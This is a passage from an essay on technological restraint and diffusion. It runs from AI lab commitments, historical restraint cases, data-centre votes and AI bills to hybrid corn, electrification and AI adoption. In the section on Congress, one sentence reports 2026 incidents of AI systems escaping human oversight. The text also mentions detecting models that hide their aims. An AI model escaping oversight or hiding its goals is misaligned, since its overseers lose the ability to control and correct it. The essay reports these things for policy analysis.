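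Anthropic made this change in the same week that it refused the Pentagon's terms. The two decisions make sense given what it stood to lose from each norm. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing certain uses, but it could go on developing its models as fast as before. If it had paused, it could have lost its place among the leading companies, and rivals that kept going would have removed much of the benefit. This is the problem with restraint by a single company in Gan's model.

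We should still be careful not to take these explanations at face value, since a company that wants to drop an expensive promise for other reasons can always point to its competitors. Conditional promises are not necessarily worse than absolute ones, since "we will hold back if you do" is a sensible offer in a trust dilemma. OpenAI's promise is weaker because it describes when the company may lower its standards but does not commit it to raise them if others do. If several companies adopt the same clause and each decides for itself when a rival has become careless, one company's lapse could give all the others an excuse to lower their standards.

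Companies could avoid this by making the same commitment together. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic but called it only "a start".

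The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, that omission matters more than the quality of the audits. Even if every company had to use a quarter of its compute for safety, five times the share in the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54% as long as they kept racing.

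## Norms, opposition and law

In Gan's model, a rule that binds every company slows AI development far more than one company's promise does. Opponents of a technology sometimes win such a rule, or stop the technology without one. A society refuses a technology if it could have it but does without it indefinitely. It delays a technology if it adopts it later than it could have, and redirects it if people build it elsewhere or in another form. Which of these happened can depend on whether we look at one country or the whole world. Germany has refused nuclear power, but China is building more reactors than any other country, so German opposition had much more effect on where reactors stand than on whether they exist.

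### Geoengineering

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts has looked for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a product to avoid losing money doesn't count. Jeffrey Heninger has studied three cases for the project.

The first is geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate, in this case by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Until 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, published a paper on it, and by 2009 scientists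 were publishing more than 50 a year.

Opponents have had more success against outdoor geoengineering experiments. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so governments rarely fund it, and environmental groups campaign against individual proposals. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a Harvard balloon flight after objections from these groups and from the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in northern Europe. The flight would only have tested equipment. Governments won't use a technique whose risks nobody has measured, and measuring them requires experiments. In late 2024 the field still consisted of modelling and a handful of small outdoor experiments, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024).

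Opponents have clearly delayed the research, but they may not have stopped anyone from using the technique. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, is not surprised that nobody has deployed it, because the particles would work within months or years and warming is not yet very expensive. The incentive for a single country is also much smaller than the global figures, which run into the trillions of dollars. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, a thousandth of the highest global figure.

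The norm deters scientists who depend on public grants and colleagues' approval more easily than it deters a company with private money. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes how a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022. The balloons were far too small to affect the climate, and Mexico responded by announcing a ban on such experiments.

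### Nuclear power

Countries with access to the same reactors have made different decisions about them. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government launched a huge building programme without a public or parliamentary debate, and France eventually got about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new plants, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011.

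That vote came soon after the Fukushima accident in Japan, which also led Germany to close its reactors. AI Impacts cites an estimate that shutting half of them cost Germany $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and carbon emissions, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The savings on nuclear waste and accident risk were about $0.2 billion.

The United States almost stopped building nuclear plants without ever deciding to give up nuclear power. In 1964 local protesters defeated a plant at Bodega Bay in California, and campaigns like theirs grew into national organisations. They failed to get a national ban, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. Heninger does not know whether activists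 intended these delays and higher costs or the regulator had no reason to care about cost.

Regulation was not the only cause. In the 1970s American demand for electricity began to grow more slowly and interest rates rose, so utilities cancelled plants they no longer needed or could no longer afford. Heninger calculates that cheaper reactors could save the country $16 billion a year if they replaced coal. If they replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero, though cleaner air would still save about 2,000 lives a year.

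Delays of this kind can lead to more delays. Korzekwa points out that builders who complete fewer plants learn less about building them cheaply, which makes the next plant harder to justify. But a new customer can make a plant easier to justify. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart. The AI Now Institute complains in *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* that the current nuclear revival almost exclusively serves AI's demand for electricity.

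### Human challenge trials

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment, so they don't have to wait for people to catch the disease. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports an estimate that such trials would have allowed Covid vaccines to be licensed one to eight months earlier, saving 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. If each death prevented saves about ten years, that is roughly 72,000 lives for each month gained. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the total loss from not using challenge trials at $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to one million lives.

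Tens of thousands of people volunteered for Covid challenge trials, but the first did not begin until March 2021, in Britain, when several vaccines were already in use. The main obstacle was the system of ethics committees that the United States created after 1974 in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa notes that people blame regulators for approving harmful trials but rarely for preventing useful ones. A company that ignored the committees would also have lost its standing with doctors and probably its chance of approval.

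The committees restrict challenge trials but do not ban them. Researchers start about 30 a year, or 2% of trials for infectious diseases, according to PharmaVoice, and a challenge trial helped a cholera vaccine win American approval in 2016. The estimates of lives lost may also be too high, because an earlier licence saves lives only if factories can produce the doses earlier.

Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is that the company or government that held back might not have received most of the benefits. Pfizer could not have charged the world for the lives saved by a vaccine that came a month sooner, and a power company earns nothing from cleaner air. The value that a company or government gave up may have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. These cases therefore show that norms can block things of great value to society, but they are weaker evidence that norms can stop a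 company from making an enormous profit.

### Counting cases of restraint

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many more candidate cases, about 160 in all, and said that many needed much more study. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons that would have spread "death dust", and nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed.

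One objection is that many of these technologies failed because they were expensive, worked badly or had better rivals. Maas accepts this for some cases, including nuclear-powered aircraft, where cost and risk were both factors. It also applies to other cases he lists, such as an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States launched needles in 1963 and they worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Maas also credits treaties with ending attempts to control the weather during the Vietnam War, but the US Air Force stopped seeding clouds there in 1972, five years before governments signed the treaty against it.

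Maas replies that we also overlook real cases. Historians seldom write about weapons that a committee rejected, and people looking back assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Both errors are probably common, so we can learn little from the number 160 about how often restraint succeeds. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, Kevin Kelly looked only for official bans by nations, religious groups or whole cultures, found about 40 in a thousand years, and concluded that people rarely reject a technology. His count leaves out cases like geoengineering research, which scientists held back for decades without any ban.

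### Nuclear weapons

In a passage that Drago quotes, Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear weapons are the true test of restraint, because they are far more powerful than any alternative. They reject nuclear power as a test because countries can burn coal or gas instead. Several countries built nuclear weapons, but nobody has used one in war since 1945, and far fewer countries have them than people once expected.

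In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald studied why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Fear of retaliation can explain why it did not attack the Soviet Union, but explains less about Vietnam and still less about Iraq in 1991, since neither enemy had nuclear weapons. Tannenwald argues that American leaders increasingly came to see using nuclear weapons as unacceptable. In 1945 they had hardly debated whether to use the bomb. By 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was complaining that people drew a "false distinction" between atomic weapons and others. His complaint is good evidence for the norm, because he felt constrained by it and wanted to get rid of it.

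A rival explanation for why nuclear weapons have gone unused is that they had little military value. Scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that small nuclear weapons would achieve little in Vietnam and might invite attacks on American bases. Public opposition also looks weaker than a taboo would imply. In a 2013 study by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, only 19% of Americans surveyed preferred a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory when conventional weapons would work equally well, but about half did when nuclear weapons were twice as likely to succeed. Presidents may be more cautious than survey respondents, since they would have to deal with the precedent they set.

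However strong the taboo against using nuclear weapons was, it did not stop the Americans and Soviets from building so many that the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine now. According to Maas, governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

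Norms were part of the reason, especially after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries without nuclear weapons eventually promised not to get them. But bombs also require enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries could produce or were willing to sell. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to stop their programmes. American protection was a partial substitute for having a bomb, so their decisions to stop fit Dafoe's theory reasonably well. North Korea, which had no security guarantee it trusted, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

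Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that nobody prevented the invention, but they underestimate how much governments slowed its spread despite its enormous military advantage. This makes it more plausible that a few leading countries could limit who else gets a dangerous AI system than that they would all decline to build it.

### Editing human embryos

Scientists have also tried to enforce a norm among themselves. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations can inherit the change. It became much easier after researchers developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2012. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until people had resolved the safety questions and reached broad agreement. They did not object to laboratory research.

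In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to protect them from HIV. Their father had the virus, but fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing it on, so the editing exposed the girls to serious risk for little benefit. He had worked largely in secret, although several foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not report him.

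Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos.

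The norm failed to prevent the first violation, but the response probably discouraged others. That was enough to delay the technology, because one experiment did not make edited children common or give China an advantage that other countries had to match. The incentive to edit embryos was also modest, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. That incentive may be growing, as in 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

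### Conditions that make restraint easier

Four conditions recur in these cases, though not all of them appear in each.

| Technology | Substitute | Suppliers | Can outsiders see a violation? | Main organised opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Cutting emissions, sea walls | Few at full scale | Yes, at full scale | Climate scientists, environmental groups |
| Nuclear power | Coal, gas, renewables | Few reactor makers | Yes, early in construction | Residents, then national movements |
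| Challenge trials | Ordinary trials | Few vaccine developers | Yes, when a company seeks approval | Ethics committees |
| Nuclear weapons | An ally's protection, for some | Few sources of bomb fuel | Usually, from large plants or tests | Existing nuclear powers |
| Germline editing | Embryo screening | Many clinics | Often only if somebody talks | Scientists |

People lose less by holding back when substitutes exist. Governments have fewer companies to watch when there are few suppliers, and they can punish violations they can see. Concentrated opponents matter because a small group with a strong reason to object is easier to organise than millions of people who would each gain a little. The table supports only tentative conclusions because all five cases involved some restraint. Measuring how much the conditions help would also require cases where they were present but restraint failed.

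AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or train the leading models. But Korzekwa points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine, whereas anyone can recognise a nuclear plant while it is being built. Maas adds that restraint is easier when a technology has no profitable uses until it is finished, but AI companies already sell every intermediate version.

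A more serious difference is that a single AI system might be enough to cause a global disaster, in which case every developer would have to comply. If ten developers each independently have a 95% chance of complying, the chance that they all do is only about 60%. By contrast, people who worry about nuclear waste think two plants are about twice as bad as one, so for them a policy that prevents half the plants removes half the harm.

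### Differential technological development

People who doubt that they can stop a dangerous technology may still be able to influence which technologies arrive first. Differential technological development, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means deliberately speeding up protective or safer technologies relative to dangerous ones. Dafoe's example for 80,000 Hours is the seatbelt. Inventing it didn't require a combustion engine, so people could have had seatbelts ready before cars became common. He also mentions defences prepared in advance, such as a vaccine against a disease that might spread, and substitutes that make the harmful technology less attractive.

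Making seatbelts available was not enough to get most Americans to wear them, and laws were also needed. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design, but in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a seatbelt. Use rose after states made it compulsory.

Dafoe thinks the idea is important but hard to apply. Someone has to find two viable paths that others are not already pursuing, and knowing even one viable next step is valuable enough to build a business on. They then have to predict where each path leads, including the later technologies that will grow out of it, and people have a poor record of predicting even the direct effects of inventions.

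Dafoe's objection is strongest for technologies that don't exist yet. Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with coal and oil. Its supporters needed much less foresight than Dafoe describes, because people already knew what was wrong with fossil fuels, and solar panels and wind turbines already worked. Drago accepts that with AI there may be less time between seeing the harm and developing the alternative.

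Dafoe also doubts how much safety research adds, because companies will pay for some of it anyway. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He suggests the market might have produced it without them, perhaps two years later. But the technique also made chatbots much more useful. If their work brought both safer and more capable models forward by two years, the gap between danger and protection did not shrink. Dafoe therefore favours work on problems that companies have little reason to solve yet, such as detecting a model that hides its aims.

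### Votes on data centres

Public opposition to AI has had its clearest victories against data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Several measures in Illinois were only advisory. Voters were mostly concerned about electricity, water, noise and land.

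Some of these votes affect planned projects. In Piqua, Ohio, Meta plans a $1 billion data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts. Residents approved a ban and removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. In June, Monterey Park, California, had voted 86% to 14% for a ban that stopped a project that was almost ready for construction, as CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters gained a veto over projects above $450 million on a former General Motors site, where Ballotpedia says the city council had been considering an $8 billion data centre. Other towns acted before anyone had proposed a data centre there, because they had seen what happened to their neighbours, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US,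 and They Lost*.

So far, the local votes have changed only where companies can build. A town that bans data centres can still use AI run in another state, just as a town that bans nuclear power still gets electricity from elsewhere. Most of the complaints concern effects on neighbours, so a company could answer them by moving to a remote site or paying for its own power station.

State governments could have a larger effect. In September, Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium until the state passes new laws, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also want a pause. One Texas site, meant mostly for Anthropic, is planned at 6.4 gigawatts, more than four times the size of Meta's project in Piqua. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres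 have about 45% of planned American capacity. If several of them act together, companies may not find enough other sites quickly, and the restrictions would then delay AI advances as well as change where AI runs.

The movement against data centres resembles the early opposition to American nuclear power, when protests at places like Bodega Bay grew into a national movement, but it has grown much faster. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. A network of groups aligned with the AI industry spent millions of dollars on the elections, but Ruddock says the spending achieved little.

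### Bills in Congress

Federal law could affect the models themselves. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three most serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

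Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

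The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with speed. It would let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow or how much a company puts into developing it, and require continued human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Such limits would resemble the common rule in Gan's model, though they would not bind companies in other countries.

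Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to Reason magazine in November 2026.

None of these bills is law, so they have not yet changed what companies build or where. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic's models keep improving at the pace METR estimated, they would advance as much in those 18 months as they used to in three years.

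However, the laws politicians are willing to propose have changed quickly. A June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three newer bills would override stronger state laws. A series of accidents may be one reason for the change. In September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding standards, citing that summer's incidents of AI systems escaping human oversight. Earlier campaigners could similarly point to Fukushima and Tuskegee as examples of harm that had already happened.

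AI companies are also a small, organised group with a strong interest in the result. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Nuclear regulators became strict partly because nobody rewarded them for approving a reactor. An AI regulator would face companies with far more money, and a White House that wants to beat China.

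### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also change a model voluntarily. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that more autonomous AI could make hacking much worse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

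This changed what the company built, but only a little. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the skill needed for hacking is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining a product it sells for writing code. Its decision is an example of redirection, since it released a slightly safer version of the model instead of delaying or withholding it.

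The change may not last, because anyone can download the model and train it further. Some evidence suggests that removing data can still help. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from a small model's training data. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training, and its other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But specialised facts about viruses are easier to separate from everything else a model learns than hacking is from programming. A determined attacker could also train for longer or choose another company's model.

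## How technologies spread after they are invented

Even a technology that nobody opposes can take decades to reach the people who could use it. After an inventor gets it to work, each user still has to hear about it, believe it is better than what they have, pay for it, and often change other things to accommodate it. These conditions differ from place to place, so people with access to the same invention can adopt it many years apart.

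### Hybrid corn

Until the 1930s, American farmers planted wind-pollinated corn. By 1918 plant breeders had worked out a practical way to raise yields by crossing inbred plants, which are weak but have vigorous offspring. Farmers planted these hybrids on about 0.1% of the nation's corn land in 1933 and 96% in 1960, according to *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn* (Sutch, 2008).

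The economist Zvi Griliches wanted to know why some states were so much faster than others. Griliches, in *Hybrid Corn*, his 1957 dissertation, fitted an S-shaped curve called a logistic to the records of 31 states:

P = K/(1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year t, K is the ceiling the share approaches, b is the speed, and a positions the curve in time. He took the starting date to be the year when hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years.

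| State | Start | Speed (b) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 10.2 | 65% |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 7.4 | 90% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Griliches argued that profit largely explained all three numbers. The starting date depended on seed companies. A hybrid bred for one climate does badly in another, so each region needed its own, and companies began where they expected to sell the most. Southern farmers weren't to blame for starting late, because the South had few good hybrids until the mid-1940s.

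His statistics on starting dates are weaker than they look. The density of corn growing predicted almost nothing about when a single district started, once he allowed for how early its neighbours had started. The relationship became strong only when he averaged districts into larger groups. Better evidence is that the key invention came from Connecticut, while commercial production began in the heart of the Corn Belt, where the customers were. One exception was a district in Florida that started before all its neighbours, mainly because of a single researcher, F. H. Hull, but did not become a centre from which hybrids spread.

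Profit explained the speed of adoption better. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reported that hybrids raised yields by roughly 15–20% everywhere. A 20% gain is eight extra bushels an acre on land that yields 40 bushels, but four on land that yields 20. Farmers with good land and a lot of corn therefore had more to gain and could see the difference sooner. Yield and corn acreage per farm together explained about two-thirds of the variation between states in the speed of adoption, and about 71% of the variation in its ceiling, the share of corn acreage eventually planted with hybrids. With capital per farm added, they explained only 39% of the variation in ceilings between districts.

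### Neighbours and trust

Sociologists had studied the same hybrid corn seed by interviewing farmers. Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, found that some farmers used it ten years or more before others, although they lived in the same area and could expect similar yields. Bohlen and Beal (1957), in *The Diffusion Process*, drew on 35 studies of how farm families took up new practices. The average farmer first tried hybrid seed about five years after hearing of it, and most planted only a few acres the first time. Farmers usually heard of new ideas through newspapers, magazines and radio, but when deciding whether to use one, they relied most on neighbours and friends and least on salesmen.

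Some farmers also stood to lose status by switching to hybrid corn, a loss that isn't counted in yields. Bohlen and Beal point out that in many communities a man gained respect by being a good judge of seed corn. Once he bought hybrid seed from a company, that skill mattered little.

Griliches replied that such differences matter for predicting which farmer will adopt first, but mostly cancel out in comparisons of whole regions. Adding an index of living standards to his comparison of states made no significant difference. He admitted that economic and social explanations were hard to separate, because poor people and poor corn land tended to be in the same places. His best evidence came from the western edge of the Corn Belt, including North Dakota, where farmers were not especially poor but the land was bad for corn.

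The two sides were mostly answering different questions, and both answers seem right. Sutch raises a harder objection about the first few years, arguing that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936. Hybrids yielded at least 1% more than ordinary corn in 164 of 166 comparisons from Iowa field tests, but farmers had to buy new seed every year, so higher yields did not guarantee higher profits. Sutch attributes early adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. Droughts in 1934 and 1936 then showed farmers that one of the hybrids could survive dry weather.

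If he is right, one powerful official made adoption start earlier. That does not undermine the comparison between regions, because most of the spread came later. Adoption in Iowa rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940.

### What imitation adds

In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied marketing, put outside persuasion and imitation into one equation. *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) tested it on eleven household products. If F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted something, then

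dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The second bracket is the share of people who have not adopted yet, and the first is the rate at which those people adopt. One part of that rate, p, does not depend on how many others have adopted and reflects influences such as advertising. The other part, qF, grows as more people adopt, because adopters talk about the product and others see them using it. If p is zero, the equation gives the same logistic curve that Griliches used, with q in place of b.

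Suppose that p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, which are typical values when we measure time in years. The table compares a product with these values to one that people adopt without copying each other, so that q is zero.

| Years since launch | Adopted, with imitation | Adopted, without imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 14% |
| 10 | 81% | 26% |
| 15 | 97% | 36% |

Half of the eventual users have the product after six and a half years with imitation, compared with 23 years without it. Imitation hardly matters at launch, but it accounts for about four-fifths of new adoptions by the time 30% of people have the product. A campaign like Wallace's would raise p, while the influence of neighbours is part of q.

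A model based on imitation can fit adoption data well even if people aren't imitating each other. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) describes another family of models, in which users differ in how much they would gain from a technology. If the price falls steadily and most people's gains are near the average, adoption again follows an S-shape, because few people find the product worth buying at first, then many do, then only a few are left. The shape of the curve therefore can't settle the argument between Griliches and the sociologists.

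The equation is also less useful for forecasting than it looks. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, warn that people have fitted it mostly to products that succeeded, so it tends to predict success. Estimating p and q well takes several years of sales data, and by then a company has already made its main investments.

### Lags between countries

Technology adoption differs much more between countries than between American states. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. In the paper's model, differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

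Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and estimated that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000. Some of this fall may be an artefact, since nobody can yet observe a 50-year lag for something invented in 2005. But *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) also found that countries caught up with each other three times as fast in technologies developed since 1925 as in older ones.

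A country can adopt a technology without using it much. For example, a country with one telephone exchange has adopted the telephone, though hardly anyone there can make a call. Fink and colleagues found that developing countries used technologies only 53% as intensively as rich ones after adopting them. For older technologies, this gap had widened even as adoption lags shrank. There are signs that it is narrowing for technologies invented since 2000.

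### Why electric factories took forty years

Rich countries can also be slow to benefit from what they invent. In a 1990 paper, the economist Paul David compared computers with the electric dynamo. Edison had a working light bulb in 1879. Twenty years later, as *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Factories took roughly forty years from the start of the electrical age to become half electrified, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*.

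The main obstacle to electrification was the design of existing factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. According to the History News Network, owners therefore had to stack the floors around the engine and run all the belts at the same speed. Many owners who switched to electricity just replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the belts, which saved little.

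The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then put machines in the order the work required, build on one floor, and switch off what they weren't using. But this usually required a new building, and owners whose old buildings were still sound had good reason to wait until they wore out. In the 1920s, when many factories had changed over, productivity in American manufacturing grew much faster than in the decade before. David estimated that the growth in electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration.

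Hybrid corn spread through Iowa in a few years partly because a farmer could try it on six acres and leave the rest of the farm unchanged. A factory owner could not test a new building on a similarly small scale.

### Invention, diffusion and national power

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because many industries can use it and each has to work out how. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more power by spreading such a technology through its economy than by inventing it first. He disputes the older view that a country rises by dominating a few new industries early and collecting most of the profits.

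One of Ding's main cases is the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the time, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms used across many industries. Another case is Japan in the 1980s, when Japanese companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. But American businesses made wider use of computers, and Japan fell behind in the 1990s. In Ding's account, the countries that did well had many ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to local needs, and this mattered more than having the few best engineers.

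The theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, and a property and stock-market crash also contributed to the collapse of Japan's growth. The argument is still a useful correction to the usual practice of measuring national strength by counting inventions. In a 2023 article, Ding averaged international rankings and found that China came about 14th in its ability to innovate and 47th in its ability to spread innovations. The Chinese government seems aware of the problem, since its AI+ Initiative set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027.

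If Ding is right, being a few months ahead with a new model matters much less than politicians suppose, because the benefits depend on years of adoption. That would weaken the case for racing. Countries that expect to share in the benefits whoever invents the technology have less reason to fear losing. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with five teams and μ equal to 1, halving the enmity between teams from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

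The theory fits worst when a technology gives a decisive advantage before it has spread. Nuclear weapons did not have to spread through the American economy to make the United States more powerful. AI could be similar if a government used it to gain a sudden military advantage, or if one company's models improved their successors so quickly that nobody else could catch up.

### How far AI has spread

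In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the lessons of electrification to AI. They distinguish between developing better methods, turning them into useful products, individuals using those products, and the slower process of changing organisations and laws to make good use of them. They argue that this last process limits how fast the whole sequence can go, so AI's economic effects will take decades even if the models improve quickly. Where mistakes are dangerous, people will also want evidence before they rely on a system. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that American hospitals had adopted, which missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it independently.

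Individuals have taken up AI far faster than households took up electricity. More than a billion people now use AI, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They needed no new wiring, since most already had a phone. A Gallup study of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 68% had asked AI for advice, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026).

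Narayanan and Kapoor accept that many people have tried AI but think how much they use it matters more, and surveys from early 2026 support them. Gallup reported in January that 12% of American employees used AI at work every day, while 49% never did. In *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years.

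Estimates of business use depend heavily on the question. The US Census Bureau found that about 10% of American businesses used AI when it asked about producing goods and services. After it began asking about any business function in late 2025, the figure rose to about 18%. The Bureau counts a shop with three employees and a bank as one business each, which helps explain why its figure is so far below 70%.

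AI use also doesn't closely follow where the technology is developed. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 28% of working-age Americans used generative AI, which put the United States 24th in the world. The figure was 64% in the United Arab Emirates, which has produced few leading models. This fits Ding's distinction between inventing and spreading a technology, though the figures include casual users, such as someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe.

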